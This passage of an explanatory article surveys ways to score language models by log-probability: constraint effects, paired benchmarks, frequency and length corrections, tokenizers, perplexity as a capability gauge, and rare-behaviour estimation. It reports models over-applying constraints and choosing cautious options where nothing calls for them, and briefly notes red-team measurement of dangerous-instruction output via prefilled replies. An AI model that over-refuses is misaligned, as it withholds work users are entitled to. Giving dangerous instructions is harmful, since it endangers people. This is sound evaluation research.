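The invented model is more sensitive to the constraint than GPT-OSS-120B but gives the wrong answer. Qwen3-4B has the largest constraint effect in the table but still gives walking about 360,000 times the probability of driving. GPT-OSS-120B answers correctly because it gives walking only a slight advantage (+0.9) even for a coffee 10 metres away. Its average shift over all distances, −2.5, would also have been enough to make driving more probable.

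Li and colleagues warn that accuracy on the car-wash question alone would make GPT-OSS-120B look like a model that reasons about the constraint. Accuracy on a pair of questions would also do so, because at every tested distance up to 200 metres the model correctly prefers walking for the coffee shop and driving for the car wash. Only the full sweep shows that the car-wash preference still varies with distance. It is debatable whether this counts against the model, since a person might also be more certain about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres.

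Effects in nats are also hard to compare between models. Doubling all of a model's logits doubles every margin and constraint effect without changing any preference, so a large effect may only mean that the model's probabilities are extreme in general. The distance at which the preference flips is easier to compare because this scaling doesn't change it. The constraint reduces that distance from 10 kilometres to 1 in Qwen3-4B, and from 5 to 2 in Qwen3-32B.

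The rest of the prompt also matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials when a short instruction for structured reasoning came before it. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer system prompts, the model was right in 6 of 20 trials with one and 0 of 20 with the other. These results are based on written answers rather than log-probabilities, but they suggest that a constraint's effect measured under one system prompt may not hold under another.

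### Pairs of sampled answers

For models that don't reveal their probabilities, Li and colleagues ask each question several times and count the answers. Let p_A be the share of constraint-respecting answers ("drive") when the constraint is active, and p_R the share of the same answer when an edit has removed the constraint. They define:

- selectivity, S = p_A − p_R
- over-activation, OA = p_R, which means applying a constraint that isn't there
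- under-activation, UA = 1 − p_A, which means missing a constraint that is there

A model that always recommends driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0. Its accuracy on questions with an active constraint, which is how benchmarks usually score this kind of failure, is perfect. To put the two on the same scale, Li and colleagues average the accuracy on both versions and call the result selective balanced accuracy, SBA = ½(p_A + 1 − p_R). Subtracting it from p_A gives an identity:

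p_A − SBA = ½(OA − UA)

Accuracy on active questions alone therefore overstates the paired score exactly when a model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. The always-drive model has OA = 1 and UA = 0, so the overstatement is 0.5, the largest possible.

Selectivity is the constraint effect measured in probabilities, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose each model in the table above chose between the two words in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. The invented model would choose driving 0.2% of the time for coffee and 12% of the time for the car wash, a selectivity of 0.12. GPT-OSS-120B would go from 29% to 89%, a selectivity of 0.60, although its margin moved less. Qwen3-4B, whose margin moved most, would have a selectivity of almost exactly 0. The rankings differ because a shift in the margin adds to the constraint effect wherever it occurs, but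 noticeably changes selectivity only near the point where the answer changes.

Li and colleagues built two benchmarks for written answers. One of them, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts covering five kinds of hidden constraint. The 14 models tested averaged 84.2% on the prompts with an active constraint. They scored 61.5% on presence constraints, where an object must be at the destination, like the car at the car wash, and 82% to 93% on the other kinds. In 19 scenarios that each had three strengths of misleading cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest, much as the distance sweeps would suggest.

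HOB includes versions with the constraint removed, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them. But these versions differ from the originals by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues audited were close enough to count as minimal.

Li and colleagues made CORE-100 to fix this. It has 100 scenarios in which one small edit removes the constraint. In one, the edit only replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged every version of each scenario. A scenario was kept only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action, the edit reversed which action was better, and the scenario passed some further checks. Ten models then answered each question seven times by choosing between two labelled options. A simple program read each choice, which avoids using an LLM judge that knows about the constraint and may enforce it where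 it no longer applies.

| Model | p_A | p_R (over-activation) | Selectivity | SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
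| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Every model over-applied constraints more often than it missed them, so active accuracy was 0.04 to 0.11 higher than the paired score for all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on active accuracy because it never missed a constraint in these scenarios, but fourth on the paired score because it chose the cautious option in 18% of the answers where nothing called for it. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, whose score is probably too high because their ratings were also used to choose the benchmark's scenarios.

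The models again did worst on presence constraints, the kind in the car-wash question. Pooled over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these constraints and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly in only 48% of its answers on the presence items, although it got the car-wash question right by log-probability. These results don't contradict each other, because the items and the readout both differ, but they show that one correct margin is weak evidence about a whole class of questions.

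CORE-100 also includes the irrelevant clause needed to control for repeated words. One version of each scenario states the prerequisite (the couch is far too heavy to carry), and another adds a clause of similar length and form that is irrelevant to the decision (the couch has a light gray cover). The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in any model. Accuracy was higher with the prerequisite than with the irrelevant clause by 16 points in Llama 4 Scout, 12 in GPT-OSS-120B, 11 in Qwen3-32B, and at most 7 in the other models, most of which had little room to improve. The gains therefore came from what the prerequisite said, not from the extra words.

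Even when a model explicitly states the obstacle, it may not act correctly. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out and are padded with figures that suggest a calculation. GLM-5.1 pointed out the obstacle but went along with the request anyway in 44.0% of cases, and identified the obstacle and declined in 27.1%. These rates don't measure how often this happens in everyday use, because the requests were selected for having already caused another model to fail. They do show that the pattern from the sweeps also occurs in written answers, where a constraint can visibly affect the output without determining it.

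Paired scoring can also reverse the conclusion about whether a remedy works. On HOB, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of prompts it got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction left p_A almost unchanged and raised over-activation by 0.05, so selectivity fell. Li and colleagues tested three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically significant improvement, of 0.04.

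### Several constraints in one prompt

Many prompts contain a handful of constraints at once, such as a length limit, a required keyword and a format. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, measure the contribution of each one separately. They take a finished response and have a model score it by teacher forcing, once with the full set of constraints C in the prompt and once more for each constraint cᵢ, with only that constraint deleted. The leave-one-out shift for the token y_t is

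δᵢ(t) = log P(y_t | C, earlier tokens) − log P(y_t | C without cᵢ, earlier tokens)

A positive value means that the constraint makes the token more probable. The value is a single difference between contexts, with no rival answer for comparison, so it lacks the protection of a margin. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a negative value may mean that the token violates the constraint, or only that deleting the constraint changed the model's predictions in some unrelated way.

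It would seem simpler to test each constraint on its own against an empty prompt. Zheng and colleagues reject this because the effect of one constraint depends on which others are present. Take two instructions, "answer in French" and "begin with a greeting", and some invented log-probabilities for "Bonjour" as the first word:

| Instructions in the prompt | log P("Bonjour") |
|---|---|
| neither | −10.0 |
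| answer in French | −7.0 |
| begin with a greeting | −6.0 |
| both | −0.5 |

The French instruction alone raises the log-probability of "Bonjour" by 3.0 nats, and the greeting instruction alone raises it by 4.0. Together they raise it by 9.5, which is 2.5 more than the sum, because "Bonjour" satisfies both. Testing each instruction alone misses this interaction. Removing only the French instruction lowers the log-probability by 5.5 nats, and removing only the greeting instruction lowers it by 6.5. These leave-one-out shifts add up to 12.0 because each includes the 2.5-nat interaction. In general, the sum of the leave-one-out shifts counts an interaction among k constraints k times, so the shifts are not shares of a total.

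Such interactions are common. Zheng and colleagues scored 15,450 responses to prompts with five to ten constraints and compared the sum of the leave-one-out shifts with the effect of deleting all constraints at once. The two would be equal if the constraints' effects added up. The total absolute difference between them was 92% of the size of the all-at-once effect, and the two had opposite signs on 31.9% of tokens.

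The individual shifts can be easy to interpret. In one response, an instruction to mention "Hardware Components" raised the log-probability of "Hardware" by 11.25 nats. In another, the prompt asked for a table but the response had none. The request had its largest effect on the word "These", lowering its log-probability by 21.3 nats, presumably because a table should have started there. Zheng and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often it works this well.

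Leave-one-out has its own weakness, which is that it misses the effect of constraints that duplicate each other. If a prompt contains both "use only lower case" and "do not use capital letters", deleting either one gives a shift near zero. Testing each alone would reveal the effect.

Zheng and colleagues use the shifts as a reward for training a smaller model. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4% on seven instruction-following benchmarks with leave-one-out shifts, 48.7% when they tested constraints alone, and 50.5% when they deleted all constraints at once. This is some evidence that the interactions carry useful information, but a training result doesn't directly validate the shifts as measurements.

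### Constraints between answers

A constraint can also hold between a model's answers to different prompts. For example, a model that classifies something as a flea should also classify it as an insect. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) expresses such requirements as logical formulas and computes the probability that a model's answers satisfy them.

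They treat each possible continuation as a statement that is either true (an acceptable continuation) or false, with a probability derived from the model's token probability. They then go through all combinations of true and false, multiply the probabilities within each combination, and add up the combinations that satisfy the formula. This is called weighted model counting. For "if flea, then insect" there are four combinations, and only "flea true, insect false" breaks the rule, so

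P(formula) = 1 − P(flea) · (1 − P(insect))

Some formulas are easy to satisfy by luck. This one would hold with probability 0.75 if a coin toss decided whether each statement was true. Richardson and colleagues therefore report the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement, (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀), where P₀ is the chance level. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and negative scores are worse than chance.

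The tests covered 12 pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. On pairs where a model should accept either a statement or its negation but not both, no model beat chance on more than about 23% of examples. On implications like the one about fleas, larger models did worse. In the Gemma-3 family, the share of examples above chance fell from 79.7% in the smallest model to 45.2% in the largest.

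One of their examples suggests why. The prompt states that *Ctenocephalides felis*, the cat flea, is a type of something. The smallest Gemma model assigns 0.07 to "flea" and 0.78 to "insect", which satisfies the formula with probability 0.98 and scores 0.94. The largest assigns 0.83 to "flea" and 0.03 to "insect", which satisfies it with probability 0.20 and scores −2.21. The larger model evidently has the better answer. But only one of the two words can fill the position, so a high probability for the specific word leaves little for the general one. A low probability for "insect" here doesn't mean the model treats the cat flea as something other than an insect. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

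They try to correct for this competition by adding a constant to each token's log-odds. The constant is larger when the model spreads its probability over many plausible continuations. The results can depend on the details of this rescaling. For "airplane" after "A computer is not an", they report a raw probability of 0.0055 and a rescaled value of 0.58, but their stated formula and figures give about 0.23. After "A computer is an", the rescaled value is close to zero either way. The model should accept exactly one of the two sentences, so it beats the chance level of 0.5 with the reported value but not with the recalculated one.

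The choice of constant also strongly affects some of the benchmark results. A model should accept exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". On pairs like this, the largest Gemma model beat chance on 23.8% of examples with the standard rescaling and on 59.4% with one of the alternatives. Scores on negation were low, and scores on implications fell with model size, under all three versions of the rescaling that Richardson and colleagues tried.

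## Correcting for length, word frequency and alternative wordings

In the prompt about the cat flea, "flea" and "insect" competed for one position, so a high probability for one kept the other's low. Multiple-choice tests that score whole answers have the same problem, and their options usually also differ in length, in how common their words are, and in how many other ways there are to say the same thing. These differences affect the options' probabilities, whereas most such influences cancel out when measuring minimal pairs and constraint effects.

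This example uses the question "Which animal follows badgers into their burrows?" and three possible answers, with invented scores in nats. Byte counts leave out the leading space.

| Answer | Tokens | Bytes | Score | Per token | Per byte | Score without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 3 | −3.0 | −3.00 | −1.00 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| a golden retriever | 4 | 18 | −8.0 | −2.00 | −0.44 | −11.0 | +3.0 |
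| a dachshund | 5 | 11 | −9.0 | −1.80 | −0.82 | −15.0 | +6.0 |

"Dog" has the highest raw score, and "a golden retriever" has the highest score per byte. "A dachshund", the best answer, has both the highest score per token and the highest PMI (pointwise mutual information, here the score with the question minus the score without it), but its per-token score is the highest mostly by luck.

### Length

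Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so adding tokens to a string can never raise its total score. The obvious correction is to divide the total by the number of tokens.

Suppose the five tokens of "a dachshund" are "a", " d", "ach", "sh" and "und", with log-probabilities of −1.0, −6.5, −1.2, −0.2 and −0.1. The last two tokens are easy to predict after "a dach", so they lower the total by only 0.3 nats. But they raise the divisor from three to five, which improves the mean from −2.9 to −1.8. If the tokenizer kept "dachshund" whole, the answer would have two tokens and a mean of −4.5, and "a golden retriever" would score higher. The total probability of "a dachshund" and what the model has learned about badgers would be the same in both cases.

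Dividing by the number of tokens also favors answers padded with predictable words. Adding three such words, each a single token with a log-probability of −0.2, raises a one-token answer's score from −3.0 to −0.9 per token.

Byte counts don't depend on the tokenizer, but dividing by them favors long spellings, which is why the retriever wins in the table. Byte counts also depend on the script. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three, so the divisor is 12 for "Москва" and 6 for "Moscow".

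Dividing by length can reverse a correct result on a minimal pair. Suppose a grammatical sentence has ten tokens and a total log-probability of −60, while its ungrammatical partner has eleven tokens and a total of −64. The grammatical sentence scores 4 nats higher in total, but the ungrammatical one scores higher per token (−5.82 against −6.00). The log-probability of the message they share cancels when we subtract one total from the other, but not after we divide the totals by different token counts.

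*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared several scoring rules on 16 multiple-choice test sets. With the largest GPT-3 model, averaging log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC-Easy. Neither rule is therefore a safe default, and a researcher who tries both and reports the better result gains some accuracy from the choice alone.

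It is not obvious why averaging helps. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that models may assign a little probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which would lower the scores of long answers more. They also suggest that byte-pair encoding produces tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in a string roughly measures how rare its words are. For example, "dachshund" is split into several tokens because it is rare. On this view, the length correction is partly a crude correction for word frequency.

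### Word frequency

A more direct correction is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio. It compares the model's score with a unigram score, which is what the sentence would get if each word's probability were simply its overall frequency, whatever the context:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log P_unigram(s)] / length of s

GPT-2 assigned "Snails died the old" a log-probability of about −34.0 nats and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about −38.1, so the ungrammatical sentence scored higher. Suppose their unigram log-probabilities are −32.2 and −38.3 (invented, but about right for words this common). SLOR is then −0.45 for the first sentence and +0.05 for the second, which ranks the grammatical sentence higher.

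SLOR can overcorrect because it subtracts the whole unigram score even where the context has made frequency irrelevant. "Francisco" is not a common word, but after "San" it is nearly certain. If its unigram log-probability is −10 and its log-probability in context is −0.1, it adds 9.9 nats to the numerator, enough to hide a grammatical error that lowers the numerator by 9.2 nats. SLOR also needs a frequency table, whose frequencies may differ from those in the model's training data. Tests by Hu and colleagues showed that correcting for frequency does not make unpaired sentences comparable.

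In a good minimal pair, most of the effect of word frequency should cancel without any correction. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested this by regenerating all 67 sets of BLiMP at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs per set at each level. The highest-frequency level used words that occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words, and the lowest used words that occur about 0.016 to 0.16 times per million. Only nouns, verbs and adjectives changed.

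Across seven base models, the log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences was on average 2.58 lower with the rarest words than with the most frequent ones. These are natural logarithms, so each word was about 13 times less probable. Accuracy on the pairs was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest words, depending on the model. The average margin also changed little, by between −0.24 and +0.10.

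The rare sentences were also very strange. White and Arase extracted word combinations, such as a verb and its object, from the sentences. In the rarest set, 86.3% of these combinations never occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 17.7% in the most common set. Average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.0%. This is good evidence that an odd message does little harm as long as both sentences share it.

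The small average hides some much larger changes. These are for six of the base models:

| Contrast | What the model has to know | Accuracy with common words | Change with rare words (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | whether a verb takes an object | 79.9% | −14.1 |
| Reflexive pronoun in an embedded clause | often, the gender of a noun | 65.3% | −9.9 |
| Gender of a reflexive pronoun | the gender of a noun | 97.4% | −7.5 |
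| Verb agreement across a relative clause | which noun the verb agrees with | 65.5% | +9.1 |

To assign "Splicers weren't readjusted" a higher probability than "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "flounce" takes no object and so can't be made passive. Correcting for word frequency can't fix the passive result, because the two verbs differ in more than frequency, and a model trained on few examples of "flounce" may not have learned how the verb works. Agreement, by contrast, depends on a visible ending, and White and Arase think rare words may even help there because they bring fewer misleading associations.

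People had trouble with these words too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the sets. In the eight sets that White and Arase had picked because models got worse on them, the share of correct choices fell from 97.7% to 87.7%, and the share of "cannot decide" answers doubled to 32.5%. Part of the models' decline therefore comes from unclear test items. When the models were asked a yes/no question about each sentence, their decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2 once White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended.

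Post-training can affect sentence scores far more than rare words do. Gemma-4-31B averaged 77.4% accuracy as a base model and 58.9% after instruction tuning. White and Arase write that instruction tuning consistently lowered this kind of accuracy, but Llama-3.1-70B's average rose slightly in their results, from 75.3% to 76.4%.

### Alternative wordings

Holtzman and colleagues use the term "surface form competition" for cases where a correct answer loses probability to more common synonyms. One of their examples is the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a less common wording of the same idea, so it can score lower than "cup".

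Their remedy is to ask how much the question *raises* an answer's probability. Suppose each string *y* expresses a single concept *c*, and people choose between wordings of that concept in the same way whatever the question *x* is. Then

P(y | x) = P(c | x) · P(y | c)

Without the question, the probability of an answer y is P(c) · P(y | c), where c is the concept that y expresses. Dividing the answer's probability given the question by this probability cancels P(y | c), the share that this wording gets among all wordings of the concept. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI).

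The probability without the question is hard to estimate, because models are not trained to score a scrap of text with nothing in front of it. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates varied wildly. They therefore keep a short piece of the prompt that indicates the kind of answer expected, which they call the domain premise:

PMI_DC = log P(y | question) − log P(y | domain premise)

For COPA, a test of cause and effect, the question might be "The bar closed because" and the domain premise is just "because". For CommonsenseQA, which the whirlpool question comes from, the domain premise is "? the answer is:". In the table of dogs, the question makes "a dachshund" e⁶ ≈ 403 times as probable, but "dog" only 1.6 times as probable.

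This domain-conditional PMI had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on which of eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models was used. The biggest gains were on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy was 33.2% with raw scores, 43.8% with per-token scores and 58.0% with PMI. These models date from 2019 and 2020, so the results don't show how much a current model would gain.

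Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings explains the gains by reversing the COPA items. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", rather than "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The scored string is then the same for every option, so different wordings don't compete for probability. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original order, but left it at about −12 in the reversed order.

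The accuracy figures are less convincing than this example. If competition were the main problem, raw scores on the reversed items should be about as accurate as PMI on the originals. Averaged over the eight models, raw scores were 71.9% accurate on the originals and 72.7% on the reversed items, while PMI was 74.8% accurate on the originals. Reversing the items recovered about a quarter of PMI's advantage, and it lowered accuracy in three models. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the reversed sentences being less natural. That is possible, but the experiment can't separate this effect from other benefits of PMI.

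PMI also removes the answer's prior probability, which we may want to keep. Once the wording cancels, the remaining ratio is P(c | x) / P(c), so an answer gets no credit for being likely in general. Suppose a description of a cough raises the probability of "a cold" from 0.30 to 0.60, and that of "psittacosis", a rare infection caught from birds, from 0.0001 to 0.01. PMI is 0.7 for the cold and 4.6 for psittacosis, although the model gives the cold 60 times the probability. By Bayes' theorem, PMI ranks the answers by how probable each one makes the question and ignores how common they are.

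PMI may fail on some benchmarks because it removes an answer's probability without the question, which can help identify the correct answer. On ARC-Easy, the largest GPT-3 model got 73.5% with raw scores but 63.3% with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of the correct answers there are stock phrases, which are probable with or without the question. On HellaSwag, the model got 53.5% with PMI, worse than with raw scores and far worse than with the per-token average. Many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are strange in themselves, and PMI subtracts the part of the score that reflects this.

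### Word boundaries and token boundaries

All these corrections start from the sum of the token log-probabilities, which is not quite the log-probability of the words. Many tokenizers attach the space to the front of the next word, so a word's last token doesn't indicate that the word has ended. Suppose a tokenizer splits "butterfly" into " butter" and "fly", and a model answering a question about caterpillars gives " butter" a probability of 0.30 and then "fly" a probability of 0.90. A program that scores the option "butter" will record log 0.30 = −1.20. The complete word "butter" has a probability of only about 0.03, which is a log-probability of −3.51.

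To correct this, the program multiplies by the probability that the next token starts a new word, is punctuation or ends the text. That requires the model's output after the final token, so the program must keep that token in the input, whereas the standard procedure drops it. The error matters most for short answers. In sentences that end in a full stop, the full stop closes the last word.

A simpler mistake with spaces is to end the prompt with one, as in "Answer: ". The option then has to start without a space, and the model has rarely seen that split in training. Biderman and colleagues warn that a prompt's exact wording, including its whitespace, can change performance significantly.

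A string can also usually be split into tokens in more than one way. The vocabulary may allow "d" + "ach" + "sh" + "und" and also "da" + "ch" + "sh" + "und". The string's probability is the sum over all such sequences, but standard scoring counts only the one that the tokenizer produces, so it gives a lower bound. The difference is often small because the same tokenizer split the training text. If the standard sequence has probability 0.0100 and the others add 0.0005, the log-probability is too low by about 0.05 nats. Long, rare words have more possible splits, so the error can be larger for them.

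### Comparing models with different tokenizers

A score per token depends partly on the tokenizer, and the effect can be large. Playcode, a company that makes coding tools, reports in *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* that one file of 2,888 characters is 681 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and 1,178 for Claude's newest tokenizer.

Suppose a model of each kind gave this file a total log-probability of −681 nats. The loss per token (the negative mean log-probability) would be 1.00 for the GPT model and 0.58 for the Claude model. If every character takes one byte, both would score 681 / (2,888 × ln 2) ≈ 0.34 bits per byte.

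Bits per byte works for comparing models on the same text, but it doesn't make scores on different texts comparable, for the same reason that bytes are a poor divisor for answers in different scripts. The scoring procedure also has to be the same for each model. Programs often split a document that is too long for a model into separate windows, so the model has to predict the first tokens of each window with almost no context. Biderman and colleagues point out that this favours models with longer context windows, since their documents need fewer splits.

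### What a falling loss says about ability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI developers use the same quantity, averaged over a large body of text, to compare their models and set shared safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The post gives the log-perplexity, or mean loss per token, of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of files from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. The scores are for the base models, before any post-training.

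According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the geometric mean of the token probabilities from 0.37 to 0.47, which adds 230 nats of log-probability over a thousand tokens.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, and proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Per-token limits would run into the same problem as with the TypeScript file. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word and would therefore appear closer to any fixed limit than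 they are. Setting the limits in bits per byte on a shared text would solve that.

There are good reasons to take the loss seriously: it needs no answer key, and it has kept falling while models have run out of room to improve on many benchmarks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply and wrote that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

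The curve is harder to interpret as a measure of ability in general. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But two indices that track capabilities do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a later METR note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which the loss does not measure.

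The cause of the break is also disputed. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

Tokenization may explain some of the flat stretch before 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He adds that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer cut the files into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the files as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and real progress would look like a standstill. This would not explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer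 changed again.

Mowshowitz reads the flat stretch mainly as a sign that OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. A comparison of GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3 strongly supports this. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

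Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight reasoning models improve at a fixed loss, using 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear model to predict each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's loss, measured in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures mean little because they come from code. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed developers to put more effort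 into post-training.

You also can't tell from a corpus average which predictions improved. Suppose that predicting one token in a hundred requires understanding what a program is for, and a new model raises the log-probability of those tokens from −5 to −1. The loss falls by 0.04. It would fall by the same amount if the model instead gained 0.05 nats on the 80% of tokens that are brackets, indentation and repeated names. Ivanov remarks that even a very capable model can have an infinite loss if it gives the letter Z a probability of zero.

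A lower loss does not reliably mean that a model handles a particular rule of grammar better. Larger models in a family usually have a lower loss, but on White and Arase's sentence pairs, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 76.6% and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77.9%.

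## Whether the score predicts what the model writes

Every score described so far is the probability of a text that a researcher chose, whereas users see text that the model generates itself. The model generates that text by drawing from the same probabilities, but a perfectly accurate score can still be a poor guide to what users will see.

### Many texts, one behaviour

Suppose a chatbot answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 30% of the time, "The capital of France is Paris." 55% of the time and "Sure! It's Paris." 10% of the time. The reply "Paris" has a log-probability of −1.20, yet the model names the right city in 95% of its answers. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that search for rare behaviours, defines the probability of a behaviour S as the sum over all texts y that show it:

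P(S) = Σ P(y), for all y in S

One chosen text supplies one term of this sum, and for long answers the term is tiny.

A margin removes part of the problem, because a tendency to reply with more than a bare city name lowers the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Lyon" equally and so cancels out. But a margin doesn't measure how much probability the two options have in total, so it can't reveal a refusal. A model might give "Yes" a log-probability 0.69 nats higher than "No" and still start nearly all its replies to a medical question with "I can't advise on that".

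Generation settings widen the gap further. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. With p = 0.9, a token with probability 0.08 is never sampled when another has probability 0.92. Temperature divides all the logits by a constant. At a temperature of 0.5, a margin of 2 nats between two tokens becomes 4, and the favoured token's share of their combined probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. Teacher-forced probabilities match the frequencies of generated text only at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded.

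Researchers accept these gaps because sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured in three ways how readily models give instructions for making dangerous substances. They computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, computed the probability of its key word given the words before it, and counted how often the key word appeared in sampled answers. The first two each take a single pass. Jones and colleagues warn that the fixed sentence may not reflect how likely useful instructions are, and the key-word measure assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Counting samples comes closest to measuring how readily a model gives such instructions, but a behaviour with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ samples, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points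 out. Seeing a one-in-100,000 behaviour once therefore means generating and checking about 100,000 answers.

### A forbidden word

One-word answers are a good place to start because they give the model few other ways to begin its response. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. Rana tested whether the word's probability *without* the ban predicts how often the model breaks the ban.

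This baseline probability, P₀, is a sum over the spellings v of the word: as given, lower case, capitalised and upper case, each with and without a leading space.

P₀ = Σ P(v) · P(the word ends after v)

The second factor corrects for word boundaries, as with "butter" and "butterfly", and so excludes "Parisian" from the total for "Paris". If "Paris" has probability 0.62 and the word ends there with probability 0.99, the version with a leading space has 0.20 and 0.98, and the other spellings add 0.01, then P₀ is 0.82. The sum is easy to get wrong. In the first version of the paper, some spellings overlapped and Rana had to cap the totals at 1. Rana later corrected this and several other errors and reran every experiment.

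The 2,500 prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense, descriptions with a clear best answer, and surreal scenes in equal numbers. A prompt entered the set only if a second language model, which never saw the intended word, gave that word as its answer. Rana then added the sentence "Do not use the word …" and sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in all, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

| Baseline probability of the word | Prompts | Answers that contain it despite the ban |
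|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

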